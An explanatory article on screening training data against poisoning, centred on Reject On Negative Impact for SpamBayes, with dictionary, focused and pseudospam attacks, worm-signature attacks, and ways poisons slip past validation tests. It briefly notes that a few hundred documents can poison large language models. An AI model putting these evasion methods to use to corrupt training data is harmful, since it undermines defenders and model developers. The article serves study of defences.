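# Reject-on-negative-impact and validation-based screening of training data, and how attackers evade it

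## How held-out performance can be used to screen training data

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training points to change how the resulting model behaves. Each such point is called a poison here, and any training point under test is called a candidate, whoever wrote it. One family of defences judges candidates by their effect on the model. The defender trains one model without the candidate and another with it, compares the two on held-out labelled examples, and rejects the candidate if it has made the model noticeably worse. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed the best-known rule of this kind, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008).

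### Training, validation and test data

Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or not spam. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Good agreement on the training examples proves little by itself, because a flexible model can memorise them. Developers therefore hold some labelled examples back. They use a validation set during development to compare versions of the model and choose settings, and they use a separate test set only at the end, to get an independent estimate of how well the finished model will do.

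The EU's AI Act makes this distinction in law. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, validation data as data used to evaluate the trained system and tune whatever training does not fit, and testing data as data used for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. The Act allows the validation set to be a separate dataset or part of the training set. This choice matters for screening because, if strangers supplied the training data, a validation set taken from it may also contain poisoned examples.

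Developers ordinarily use a validation set to choose between models. Screening instead keeps the learning method the same and changes the training data by one example. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) calls held-out examples used this way a quiz set, but "validation set" is more common and covers both uses.

### How poison gets into the data

Developers would have little need to screen training data if they wrote every example themselves, but few can afford to. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out that many organisations lack the time and money to gather and label data, so they collect it from outside sources that they cannot vouch for. Security filters also need new outside data to stay effective because spam and malware keep changing, and attackers help to write that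 data.

For example, an email filter that retrains every week on all incoming mail will train on whatever anyone sends. Nelson and colleagues call this the contamination assumption, and argue that it still holds when training is more careful. If users label their mail by hand, they will label the attack messages as spam, because they are spam. If the filter retrains only on its own mistakes, the attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter gets wrong. The attacker doesn't have to control the label in any of these cases. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the same problem for malware detection in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus signatures or other outside methods then supply the labels.

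Poisoned training data can look harmless. Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and who first sends the innocent message "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages contain the same words, so a filter that only counts words cannot tell them apart. If it trains on the innocent message as legitimate mail, it becomes more likely to let the sales pitch through. The attacker's main difficulty is timing, because the filter has to retrain on the innocent messages before the campaign starts.

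It is hard to say how often training data is poisoned outside laboratories. NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over training, but it lists a few documented cases. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, and users corrupted it within 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted similar but not identical samples from one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, so that the VirusTotal service would misclassify that family. All three attacks relied on the system continuing to learn after release.

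Attackers can also reach language models through the open web, since much of the models' training text comes from pages that anyone can publish. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who want to spoil the data that chatbots learn from as a form of activism rather than fraud. In the experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents compromised models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree. The training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A defender who screens such a corpus therefore has to find a few hundred documents among billions of words.

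### What the attacker is after

An indiscriminate attack raises errors on many inputs. For example, an attacker might aim to make a spam filter send so much legitimate mail to the spam folder that the user switches the filter off. NIST classifies such attacks as "availability poisoning".

A targeted attack changes a model's output on one input, or a narrow kind of input, and leaves its other outputs unchanged. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to stop a client from seeing a competitor's bid for a contract.

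A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned training data and shows only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. According to Cinà and colleagues, the attacker usually adds training examples that contain the trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and gives them a chosen label, so the model learns to associate the trigger with that label.

Barreno and colleagues treat the difference between indiscriminate and targeted attacks as a spectrum. The difference between poisoning of any kind and evasion is clearer. In evasion, the attacker disguises an input to get it past a trained model, so screening the training data does not directly protect against it.

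### Marginal impact and the rejection rule

The test needs three ingredients: a training set T, a validation set V with known labels, and a candidate z, which is an example together with its label. Write A(T, V) for the accuracy on V of a model trained on T, meaning the share of the items in V that the model gets right. The marginal impact of z is the change in that accuracy when z joins the training set:

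Δ(z) = A(T + z, V) − A(T, V)

A positive value means that the model does better on V with z than without it, and a negative value means that it does worse. The defender picks a rejection threshold τ, which is zero or more, and refuses z if

Δ(z) < −τ

Suppose V holds 100 labelled emails, and a filter trained on T classifies 94 of them correctly. The defender adds z to T and retrains from scratch with the same method, and the new filter classifies 89 correctly. The marginal impact of z is 89 − 94 = −5 items, or −0.05 as a share. If the threshold is 3 items, the defender rejects z because −5 is below −3. If the new filter had classified 92 correctly, the defender would have kept z despite the drop of 2 items.

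The count of 5 is a net figure. The second filter may have corrected 2 of the earlier errors and made 7 new ones, which would give the same Δ(z).

In NIST's summary, the method has no threshold and excludes any sample that lowers accuracy when added. (The same passage wrongly expands RONI as "Region of Non-Interest".) Barreno and colleagues reject a candidate only if it causes substantially more errors. The difference matters in practice because any training example, even an honest one, can change how a borderline email in V is classified. With τ at zero, the defender would discard a good deal of honest data because of one or two such changes. A higher τ keeps that data but also admits poisons that do a little damage.

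Δ(z) also depends on T and V. One message among twenty shifts a filter's word counts far more than the same message among ten thousand, and a different V contains different borderline items. Defenders can reduce the effect of chance by repeating the test with several random choices of T and V and averaging the results, as Nelson and colleagues did, but they must still decide how to draw the sets. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) describes RONI as measuring a point's leave-one-out effect (the change in performance when one point leaves the training set) on subsets of the data, and criticizes it for not specifying which subsets to draw. That choice can affect both the share of flagged points that are at fault and the share of faulty points that the method flags.

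Screening can also use measures other than accuracy. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) includes a test of RONI on regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. The natural measure there is the average squared error on V, and a candidate is harmful if it raises that error.

### How this differs from outlier filtering

A much more common way to clean training data is to remove the points that look strange. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) describe the general procedure in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. The defender scores every point in the dataset by how anomalous it is, discards the highest-scoring points in each class (the top 5%, say), and trains on the rest. The simplest score is the distance from a point to the centre of its class. If x is the list of numbers that describes an email, and μ is the average of those lists over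 all emails with the same label, the score is the length of x − μ. Another common score is the distance from a point to its fifth-nearest neighbour.

Such filters assume that an effective poison must look different from clean data, because one that closely resembled clean data would hardly change the model. They therefore guess a point's effect from its appearance. Marginal impact measures the effect of z directly, at least as far as it changes performance on V, regardless of what z looks like.

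A distance filter and a validation-based screen can disagree about the same point. A distance filter may discard a legitimate email in a language the user seldom receives because it lies far from the centre of its class, even though training on it might not hurt validation performance. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* criticises outlier detection in general because it can pick out harmless oddities, since its scores have no connection to the particular prediction that has gone wrong. Conversely, a point close to its neighbours may still move the model's boundary enough to cause errors on several validation items.

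One of the filters that Koh and colleagues describe is closer to a performance test. It trains a model on the whole dataset, including the poisoned points, and discards the points that the model fits badly. This filter scores a suspect point by the model's error on that point, whereas the marginal-impact test uses the model's error on the points in V. A model can fit a mislabelled email very badly even if training on that email doesn't change how it classifies any validation item.

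The terms used in the literature can obscure this difference. *Manipulating Machine Learning* describes RONI as an attempt to identify outliers, but it defines an outlier as a point that degrades performance too much when added, regardless of how the point looks.

Outlier filters need no labelled reference set, and they can score a whole dataset without training a new model for each point.

### Three assumptions behind the test

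The rule can only reject a poison that turns more items in the validation set V from right to wrong than from wrong to right. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* points out a similar premise in data cleaning, where methods that rely on a downstream model assume that corrupt data affect performance on the test set. Whether the premise holds depends on how much V has in common with the inputs that the attacker cares about. As Koh and colleagues observe, an attacker who wants particular predictions to go wrong knows those inputs, having chosen them, while the defender may not know the attacker's goal in advance.

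The rule also assumes that harmful points do detectable harm individually. The formula adds a single z to T, but an attack usually adds many poisons together, and their joint effect may not equal the sum of their separate marginal impacts. Screening point by point will stop a harmful batch only if enough of its points each do measurable damage above τ on their own.

Finally, the reference data, both T and V, have to be clean. If T already contains poison, the first model is already damaged, and more of the same poison may make little difference to it. If some labels in V are wrong, a correctly labeled candidate can lower the model's score, and poison that agrees with the wrong labels can raise it. *Manipulating Machine Learning* notes that the sampled validation set may contain outliers. Defenders therefore try to run the test with trusted data, which they believe to be free of poison. They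 can at least get the labels by having people classify the examples by hand or, as Barreno and colleagues suggest, by watching what an input does on a test system.

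## 2004 to 2008: Poisoned spam filters and the first test of the rule

Before anyone proposed screening a spam filter's training mail, people in the anti-spam business disagreed about whether poisoning a Bayesian filter was practical. These filters learn from labelled mail how strongly each word suggests spam and combine the word scores to judge a new message. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that opinions seemed to follow commercial interest. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, claimed that poisoning worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian one, claimed that it had little effect. Paul Graham, a pioneer of the method, had argued in 2002 that spammers would need words that are unusually common in one person's legitimate mail, such as the names of friends, and couldn't find out what those words were.

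The disagreement also confused two kinds of attack. Some attacks get spam delivered, and others make the filter block legitimate mail by turning innocent words into evidence of spam. Most of the published experiments were of the first kind, and many of those tested evasion, in which the spammer adds words to a message to get that same message past a filter. In a test that Graham-Cumming presented in 2004, only 0.04% of messages padded with random words got through. Wittel and Wu had more success the same year against SpamBayes, an open-source filter, by adding 50 common English words to each spam message. Critics objected that their test emails had very little header information, which most Bayesian filters use heavily.

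Also in 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd tried to make a filter block legitimate mail. They added common English words to the spam they used to train and test it. The filter's precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. They suggested ignoring common words, or moving scores towards neutral for any words an outsider could easily guess.

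Graham-Cumming then tried his own poisoning attack on a filter that retrained on its own verdicts. He sent it spam messages that each contained one made-up eight-letter word, to dilute the scores of the real spam words. He needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered, and the attack also made the filter slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. He concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or possible to defeat.

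### Attacks on worm-signature generators

Researchers in network security faced a similar problem. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. Intrusion detection systems look for its signature, a pattern of bytes that identifies its traffic. Worms spread while people were still writing signatures by hand, so Kim and Karp set out in *Autograph* (2004) to generate signatures automatically.

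Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, turned automatic signature generators against the networks they protected. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, explains how the attack works on Autograph. The attacker's machine first scans the network, as an infected machine would, so Autograph starts to treat its traffic as worm traffic. The machine then sends packets that imitate legitimate requests for a particular resource. Autograph derives a blocking rule from those packets, and the rule also blocks legitimate users.

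One apparent remedy is to check every new signature against a store of known normal traffic before using it. Like the RONI test, this check uses held-out examples to judge the result of training, but it discards a finished signature instead of a training point. *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (Chung and Mok, 2007) presents two attacks that such a check could not stop as long as normal traffic had certain common characteristics. In the paper's analysis and experiments with two other generators, Polygraph and Hamsa, the attacks blocked between 10% and 100% of web requests to CNN.com, Amazon.com and Google.com.

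*Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) showed that an attacker can succeed even if every training label is correct. One version of Polygraph builds its signature from the byte strings shared by all its worm samples. Suppose the worm's author adds 400 meaningless strings to every early copy. The signature then requires all 400, and a new copy can get past it by leaving one out. Once Polygraph has seen such a copy and updated the signature, the author drops another string, and so on.

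Newsome and colleagues modelled an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines. A worm that disguised its code as thoroughly as possible infected 4,990 machines before Polygraph had a correct signature, but 330,000 when the extra strings were added. The model favoured the defender because it assumed that every updated signature reached all machines instantly.

They also attacked a Bayesian version of Polygraph, which scores byte strings much as a spam filter scores words. The attacker adds strings that occur together in a small share of normal traffic, so Polygraph must either block that traffic or let the worm through. Newsome and colleagues suggested that a spammer could similarly add words typical of job offers to spam, so that a filter trained on it would block real job offers.

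In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues suggested checking a trained intrusion detector on a special test set of known intrusions, variants of them and similar random points. If the detector missed unusually many intrusions, someone might have tampered with its training. They presented this as speculation and left the testing to future research. The check might reveal that training had gone wrong, but not which examples were responsible. Four of the five authors also worked on the 2008 spam-filter paper, where RONI applies a similar check to one candidate training example at a time.

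### How SpamBayes scores a message

Nelson and colleagues chose SpamBayes as their target because it relied entirely on machine learning and had more than 700,000 downloads. The filter splits each email into tokens, which are mostly words, and scores each token by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. Let N_S be the number of spam messages in the training set and N_H the number of legitimate ones. N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those messages that contain the token w. The raw score of w is

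P_S(w) = N_H N_S(w) / (N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w))

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by N_S N_H shows that the score is the share of spam that contains w, divided by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate mail that contains w. A token that appears only in spam scores 1, one that appears only in legitimate mail scores 0, and one that is equally common in both scores 0.5.

A raw score is unreliable if only one or two messages contain the token. SpamBayes therefore mixes it with a prior guess x:

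f(w) = [s / (s + N(w))] x + [N(w) / (s + N(w))] P_S(w)

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain w, and s controls how much the prior guess counts. As N(w) grows, f(w) moves closer to the raw score.

To classify a new message, SpamBayes takes at most 150 of its tokens, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores by Fisher's method, a standard way to pool independent statistical tests. The result is two numbers: H, which is close to 1 if the tokens point to spam, and S, which is close to 1 if they point to legitimate mail. The message's score is

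I = (1 + H − S) / 2

By default, SpamBayes marks a message as legitimate if I is at most 0.15, as spam if I is above 0.9, and as unsure otherwise. If a message has strong evidence on both sides, H and S are both close to 0, so I is about 0.5 and the verdict is unsure. Nelson and colleagues count an unsure verdict on legitimate mail as nearly as bad as a spam verdict. Some email programs move unsure messages to a separate folder that the user has to search, and others leave them in the inbox for the user to sort by hand.

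### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

Nelson and colleagues wanted to make SpamBayes block legitimate mail. Their attacker could write the body of an email but not choose its headers, and they assumed that the filter would always train on the attack emails as spam, which is their correct label.

The dictionary attack is indiscriminate. The attacker fills an email with tens of thousands of words, and once SpamBayes has trained on it as spam, all of those words look more like spam. Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a client's name appears in 10 of the legitimate ones and in no spam. Its raw score is 0. If 101 dictionary emails that contain the name join the spam, the score becomes (101/5,101) / (101/5,101 + 10/5,000), or about 0.91. A more common word, in 200 of the legitimate messages and 50 of the spam messages, moves only from 0.20 to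 0.43. The attack therefore does most damage to the rarer words that had marked a message as legitimate. A whole dictionary includes most of these words, so the attacker doesn't have to guess them, which Paul Graham thought spammers could not do.

The experiments used mail from a public collection of 92,189 messages, built for spam research from the emails of the energy company Enron. In the main test, SpamBayes trained on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. One version of the attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and another used the 90,000 most frequent words in postings to Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. When attack emails made up 1% of the training messages, the Usenet version caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most users would gain nothing from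 keeping the filter on.

The 1% figure counts messages, not words. Nelson and colleagues report that at 2% of messages, the Usenet attack emails contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail combined. A defender could look for such long emails without training a model, but an attacker could respond with shorter ones.

The focused attack aims to block a particular legitimate email, such as a competitor's bid. The attacker sends spam containing words likely to appear in that email, such as the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and simulated an attacker who guessed each word of the target with a fixed probability. They added 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000, or 6% of its size (the paper gives 16%). When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the verdict changed for 12 of the 20 targets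 (60%). With 100 attack emails and half of the words guessed, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time.

Partial guesses work because the words in the attack emails gained a lot in spam score, while the target's other words lost only a little. The loss is small because each attack email raises N_S, so a word that the email leaves out appears in only a slightly smaller share of spam.

Nelson and colleagues treat the dictionary and focused attacks as the same attack, carried out by attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Adding a word to an attack email doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's spam score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. An attacker who knows nothing about the next legitimate email should therefore include every possible word, which a dictionary approximates. An attacker who knows the email exactly can get the same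 effect on it using only the words it contains. The focused attack email is much shorter, and because it hardly affects other mail, it is also harder to detect by its effect on a validation set.

### The first RONI test

To test RONI, Nelson and colleagues randomly drew a training set T of 20 messages and a validation set V of 50 from the pool of training mail. They averaged each candidate email's marginal impact over five independent draws. Half of the mail was spam, so V held about 25 legitimate messages.

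Because T is small, the effect of one email is visible. If T has 10 spam and 10 legitimate messages, and a word appears in one legitimate message and no spam, a single dictionary email raises the word's raw score from 0 to 0.48. In a training set of 10,000 messages with the same proportions, the same email would raise it to only 0.002. But ordinary spam also has a larger effect on a small T, so the test works only if attack emails do clearly more damage than ordinary spam.

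The candidates were 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack. Nelson and colleagues tested each variant 15 times. For every candidate, they counted how many legitimate messages in V the filter stopped recognising as legitimate after training on it.

| Candidate | Average loss of correctly passed legitimate messages |
|---|---|
| Dictionary attack email | at least 6.8 |
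| Ordinary spam | at most 4.4 |

Any rejection threshold between 4.4 and 6.8 separates the two groups perfectly. RONI therefore caught every dictionary email without rejecting any ordinary spam.

This result is encouraging, but the gap is only 2.4 messages wide, and Nelson and colleagues found it in the same emails they used to report the success rate, so a threshold chosen this way may do worse on new mail. The largest loss among the 120 ordinary messages was 4.4, and a sample of several thousand might well include a few larger losses. The test also had no legitimate emails as candidates, so it did not measure how often RONI would reject them. Nelson and colleagues called the experiments preliminary and planned to use larger test sets and more varied numbers of attack emails. They published a larger test in 2010.

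RONI failed against the focused attack because it could not distinguish focused emails from ordinary spam. Nelson and colleagues explain that a dictionary email affects mail of every kind, including messages already in the training pool, whereas a focused email targets a message that has not arrived yet. If the emails in V don't mention the competitor or its products, raising the scores of those words changes few of the filter's decisions on V. A larger V drawn from the same past mail would help only if it contained messages similar to the target.

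The paper also tests a defence that uses held-out mail but doesn't reject any training messages. The defence trains a filter on half of the mail and uses the other half to reset the score limits for "spam" and "unsure", since a dictionary attack should raise the scores of all messages but leave their ranking largely intact. Under attack, the filter no longer marked legitimate messages as spam, but it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails were only 1% of the inbox.

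In the SpamBayes mailing list thread *interesting paper*, Justin Mason (2008) said he had not seen spammers use the similar attack he had helped publish in 2004, but thought RONI might be worth implementing. Van Gasse (2008) replied that he already did something like it by intuition when he trained his filter by hand.

### Voting by models from different time slices

In the same year, *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) introduced another method of cleaning training data, this time for intrusion detection. It was designed for anomaly detectors, which learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the detector learns it as normal and misses it later. The defender can't easily remove such attacks by hand, because real traffic datasets are too large and complex to label.

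Cretu and colleagues assumed that any one attack would appear for only a short time. They divided 300 hours of traffic into slices of three hours and trained a separate detector, or micromodel, on each. All 100 micromodels then judged every packet in the next 100 hours of traffic. Let L_i be 1 if micromodel i finds a packet abnormal and 0 if it finds it normal. The packet's score is

score = (w_1 L_1 + w_2 L_2 + … + w_N L_N) / W

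where N is the number of micromodels, w_i is the weight of micromodel i and W is the sum of the weights. The weights can all be equal, or each can be the number of packets that the micromodel trained on. If the score is above a chosen limit, the defender removes the packet, and a final detector trains on what is left.

The method greatly improved a detector called Anagram. When Anagram trained on the raw traffic of three servers, it caught none of the attack packets in the test traffic. After the cleaning, it caught all of them and raised false alarms on at most 0.34% of packets. A detector called Payl improved less. On one server, its detection rate rose from 0% to about 77%, while its false alarms rose from 0.84% to 6.64%. These are best-case figures, since Cretu and colleagues chose the voting limit that gave the best detection.

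Voting uses the micromodels to check whether a packet looks normal compared with traffic from other times, while RONI measures whether training on an example makes the detector worse. A harmless but rare packet can therefore fail the vote. Cretu and colleagues accept this, and even want to remove data such as the random parts of web cookies, because it doesn't help the detector model normal traffic. RONI would keep a rare example if it did no measurable harm on V. Voting also takes less computation per candidate, because the defender trains the micromodels once and reuses them for every packet, while RONI requires training a new model for each candidate on every draw.

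The outcome of the vote depends on how long the attack lasts. If the limit is 35% and all micromodels have equal weight, a poison passes once at least 65% of them have learned to treat it as normal. To test this weakness, Cretu and colleagues put the same attack packet into every slice and into the traffic they were cleaning. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, depending on the server. They proposed that sites share their models of abnormal traffic, so that an attacker would have to poison all the sites during the same period. With RONI, an attacker gains nothing merely by repeating a poison for weeks, as long as T and V are clean. But RONI needs a validation set with known labels, and Cretu and colleagues had no practical way to get one for network traffic on this scale.

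## 2010: The calibrated test, its errors and its cost

In the 2008 experiment, any rejection threshold between 4.4 and 6.8 lost messages would have worked, but a defender who has never seen an attack can't know that range. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues published a version of RONI that sets its threshold by first testing ordinary mail. They also measured how often the test rejects legitimate mail, which the first experiment had left out, and how well the filter works after screening. Nelson describes the same algorithm, with almost the same results, in his doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010). He notes that Udam Saini discussed a preliminary version in a 2008 master's thesis.

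### Setting the threshold from ordinary mail

The defender begins with an initial training set X and a set Z of candidates, and then takes five steps:

1. Set aside a calibration set C, chosen at random from X. In the experiment, X held about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, and C held 25 legitimate messages and 25 spam messages.
2. Draw several pairs of sets at random from the rest of X. Each pair consists of a training set T and a validation set V (the paper's "quiz set") that have no message in common, though different pairs may overlap. Barreno and colleagues drew three pairs, with 100 messages in every set.
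3. Train a "before" classifier on each T. Count how many legitimate messages in the matching V it passes and how many spam messages it catches.
4. Add one message from C or Z to T, train an "after" classifier, and count again. Do this for all three pairs and average the changes. Repeat for every message in C and Z.
5. Find the median and the standard deviation of the changes that the calibration messages caused, separately for legitimate mail and for spam. Reject a candidate if either of its own average changes is more than three standard deviations below the median.

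Write ΔL(z) for the average change in the number of legitimate messages passed (true negatives) when z joins the training set, and ΔS(z) for the average change in the number of spam messages caught (true positives). If m and s are the medians and standard deviations from the calibration set, the defender rejects z when

ΔL(z) < m_L − 3s_L  or  ΔS(z) < m_S − 3s_S

Suppose the calibration messages change the legitimate count by a median of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.4 messages. The limit is then −1.2. A candidate that lowers the count by 1, 2 and 1 on the three validation sets has an average change of −1.33, so the defender rejects it. The defender accepts a candidate that lowers the count by 1 on each set, because its average change is −1.

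The limit is less reliable if C contains attack emails, because one extreme value can inflate the standard deviation even though it hardly moves the median. If one of the 50 calibration messages were a dictionary email that made the filter classify 5 fewer legitimate messages correctly, the standard deviation in this example would roughly double, and the limit would drop from −1.2 to about −2.4. If 10 of the 1,000 messages in X are attack emails, the chance that at least one lands in C is about 40%. An attacker who gets a few emails into the mailbox before screening starts can therefore loosen the test for later emails.

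### Errors on ordinary mail

Barreno and colleagues first ran RONI on 1,000 ordinary messages from the public collection used in the 2008 experiments. They divided the messages into 20 parts and used each part in turn as a test set, with five trials of RONI each time. On average, RONI wrongly rejected 2.8% of the legitimate messages and 3.1% of the spam.

The observed rates are more than ten times what a normal distribution would produce. If the changes were normally distributed, about 0.13% of messages would fall more than three standard deviations below the mean on one count, and at most 0.27% on either. The changes are probably far from normal, since many emails alter no verdicts and a few alter several. A calibration set of 50 messages is also too small to show the effect of the worst 3% of ordinary messages, because it would contain only one or two of them on average.

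To see how these rejections affected the filter, Barreno and colleagues trained SpamBayes once on all 1,000 messages and once on those that RONI had kept. They then repeated the test with three dictionary attacks. The emails in the first contained an English dictionary, those in the second contained the most common words on Usenet, and those in the third contained every possible word. The third is a theoretical worst case, because nobody could send such an email. Attack emails made up 1% of the training messages.

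| Training mail | Legitimate mail passed | Spam caught |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no screening | 97% | 80% |
| No attack, RONI | 95% | 87% |
| English dictionary attack, no screening | 66% | 98% |
| Usenet attack, no screening | 47% | 99% |
| Attack with every possible word, no screening | 4.6% | 100% |
| Any of the three attacks, RONI | 95% | 87% |

Without an attack, RONI reduced the share of legitimate mail that the filter classified correctly by two percentage points, or about 10 of the roughly 500 legitimate test messages. The filter marked nearly all of those messages "unsure" instead. The size of the loss is slightly uncertain, because Barreno and colleagues give the figure before RONI as 97% in their table but 98% when they summarize the losses. Nelson's thesis has the same mismatch between text and table.

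The filter improved on spam, from 80% to 87%, although Barreno and colleagues had expected it to get worse because RONI was throwing away honest training data. They suggest that some ordinary emails do the filter more harm than good, perhaps because they resemble attack emails. But a simpler explanation also fits the two changes: the screened filter may give somewhat higher spam scores to everything. A defender could get a similar trade-off by lowering SpamBayes's two score limits a little, without discarding any mail. Barreno and colleagues did not compare RONI with that adjustment, so it isn't clear that RONI improved the training data.

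### Dictionary attacks

RONI rejected every dictionary email of all three kinds. Each one's effect on the filter's error rates was more than five standard deviations from the median, well beyond the limit of three. The filter therefore trained on the same messages as it would have without an attack, so the last row of the table matches the second.

The table also shows why it helps to measure accuracy on legitimate mail and spam separately. A dictionary attack raises the spam score of nearly every message, so the filter passes less legitimate mail but catches more spam. With the English dictionary, the share of legitimate mail passed fell by 31 points, while the share of spam caught rose by 18. On a validation set with equal numbers of both, overall accuracy would have fallen from 88.5% to 82%, a drop of only 6.5 points, or about a fifth of the drop for legitimate mail.

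Even when the test detects every attack, most of the emails it rejects can be ordinary ones. In a mailbox with 1,000 ordinary messages and 10 dictionary emails, the defender would reject all 10 attack emails and about 30 ordinary messages, so three out of four rejected messages would be ordinary. These errors matter little if the defender only keeps the rejected messages out of training and still delivers them, but they would matter if the defender also blocked the senders.

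### Focused attacks

The focused attack, in which the attacker guesses words from one future email and sends them as spam, usually got past the calibrated test. RONI rejected 7% of the attack emails when the attacker guessed 10% of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker guessed all of them. According to Barreno and colleagues, the rate rises because an attack email with more of the target's words also shares more words with other mail, including mail in the validation sets. RONI also rejected 3.1% of ordinary spam, so it was only a little more than twice as likely to reject an attack email containing 10% of the target's words.

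The next table gives the results of 35 focused attacks, again with attack emails making up 1% of the training messages. "Unsure" targets are those that SpamBayes neither passed nor marked as spam.

| Words guessed | Target passed, no screening | Target passed, RONI | Target marked as spam, no screening | Target marked as spam, RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% | 0% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
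| 50% | 5.8% | 19% | 23% | 20% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% | 79% | 62% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% | 86% | 66% |

When the attacker knew every word of the target email, RONI saved 21% of targets. SpamBayes still marked 66% as spam and left 13% unsure. The share of targets saved is close to the share of attack emails rejected, 25%, probably because the emails in one focused attack all contain the same guessed words. They therefore have similar marginal impacts, and the test tends to reject all of them or none. If it had instead removed a quarter of the emails from every attack, the rest would probably have been enough to block most targets.

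Screening also reduces how much the attacker gains by guessing more of the words. The filter passed about a fifth of the targets whether the attacker had guessed 50%, 90% or 100%. Guessing more still moved many targets from "unsure" to "spam", where the recipient is less likely to find them.

These figures contain two inconsistencies. The percentages for the three verdicts in the 10% row under RONI add up to 102.7%, which is too far above 100% to be rounding error. Nelson's list of experimental settings gives RONI training sets of 2,000 and 10,000 messages and an attack share of 10%, but his text and results describe about 1,000 messages and 1%. The broad result doesn't depend on either inconsistency, since the 2008 test had already failed against focused emails.

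Nelson's thesis describes a third attack, which he calls pseudospam. The attacker sends the text of a harmless message, such as a newspaper article or a legitimate email, with the headers that the attacker's later spam will carry. If the recipient labels these messages as legitimate, the filter learns to associate the headers with legitimate email. SpamBayes normally misclassified about 10% of the attacker's spam, counting "unsure" verdicts as errors. When the attack messages made up 1% of the training set, it misclassified more than 80%.

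Nelson's RONI results cover only the dictionary and focused attacks, but pseudospam would probably pass the test as well. He found that pseudospam had a minimal effect on other mail, because other senders' spam generally has different headers. A validation set would show the damage only if it already contained spam from the same sender.

### Why the training sets are small

A training set of 100 messages seems wasteful when the defender has 950 available, but in a larger set one email would hardly change anything. The table adds the 2010 size to the earlier example of a word that appears in a tenth of the legitimate messages and in no spam. It gives the word's raw spam score before and after the filter trains on one dictionary email:

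| Size of T (half spam) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (the 2008 test) | 0 | 0.48 |
| 100 (the 2010 test) | 0 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.002 |

Barreno and colleagues used a set five times as large as the 2008 set, so each email had less effect. The calibration step adjusted the limit to match.

Using a training set of only 100 messages also lets the defender see the effect of a whole attack by testing one email. One attack email added to 100 messages makes up about 1% of the data, the same share as ten attack emails in a mailbox of 1,000. If the ten emails contain the same words, the small classifier trained with the one attack email goes wrong in much the same way as the full filter would. This partly answers the objection that testing training examples one at a time misses their joint effect.

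The test works only if the attack emails resemble one another. Each of Nelson's dictionary emails contained a full list of 25,000 to 98,568 words. An attacker who split the dictionary over more, shorter emails to get around a length limit would also evade RONI more easily. If each email contained a twentieth of the dictionary, a 1% share of them would do less damage than a 1% share of complete dictionaries, but testing one email would measure only the damage done by its own twentieth. The RONI experiments used no split dictionaries, so the perfect detection rate applies to attackers who make no attempt to hide.

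### The smallest change that a validation set can show

The size of V also limits the test. The test counts changed verdicts, so with three validation sets the smallest nonzero average change is a third of a message. The test misses smaller effects. For example, a candidate that raised the score of every legitimate message in V from 0.02 to 0.14 would have a marginal impact of zero, although it would have brought all of them close to 0.15, where SpamBayes starts labeling messages "unsure".

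Many poisons also affect so few messages that a small sample can miss them all. Suppose the three validation sets don't overlap and each is half legitimate mail, which gives 150 legitimate messages in all. If a poison changes the verdict on 1% of legitimate mail, the chance that it affects none of the 150 is 0.99^150, or about 22%. If it changes the verdict on 0.1%, the chance is 86%.

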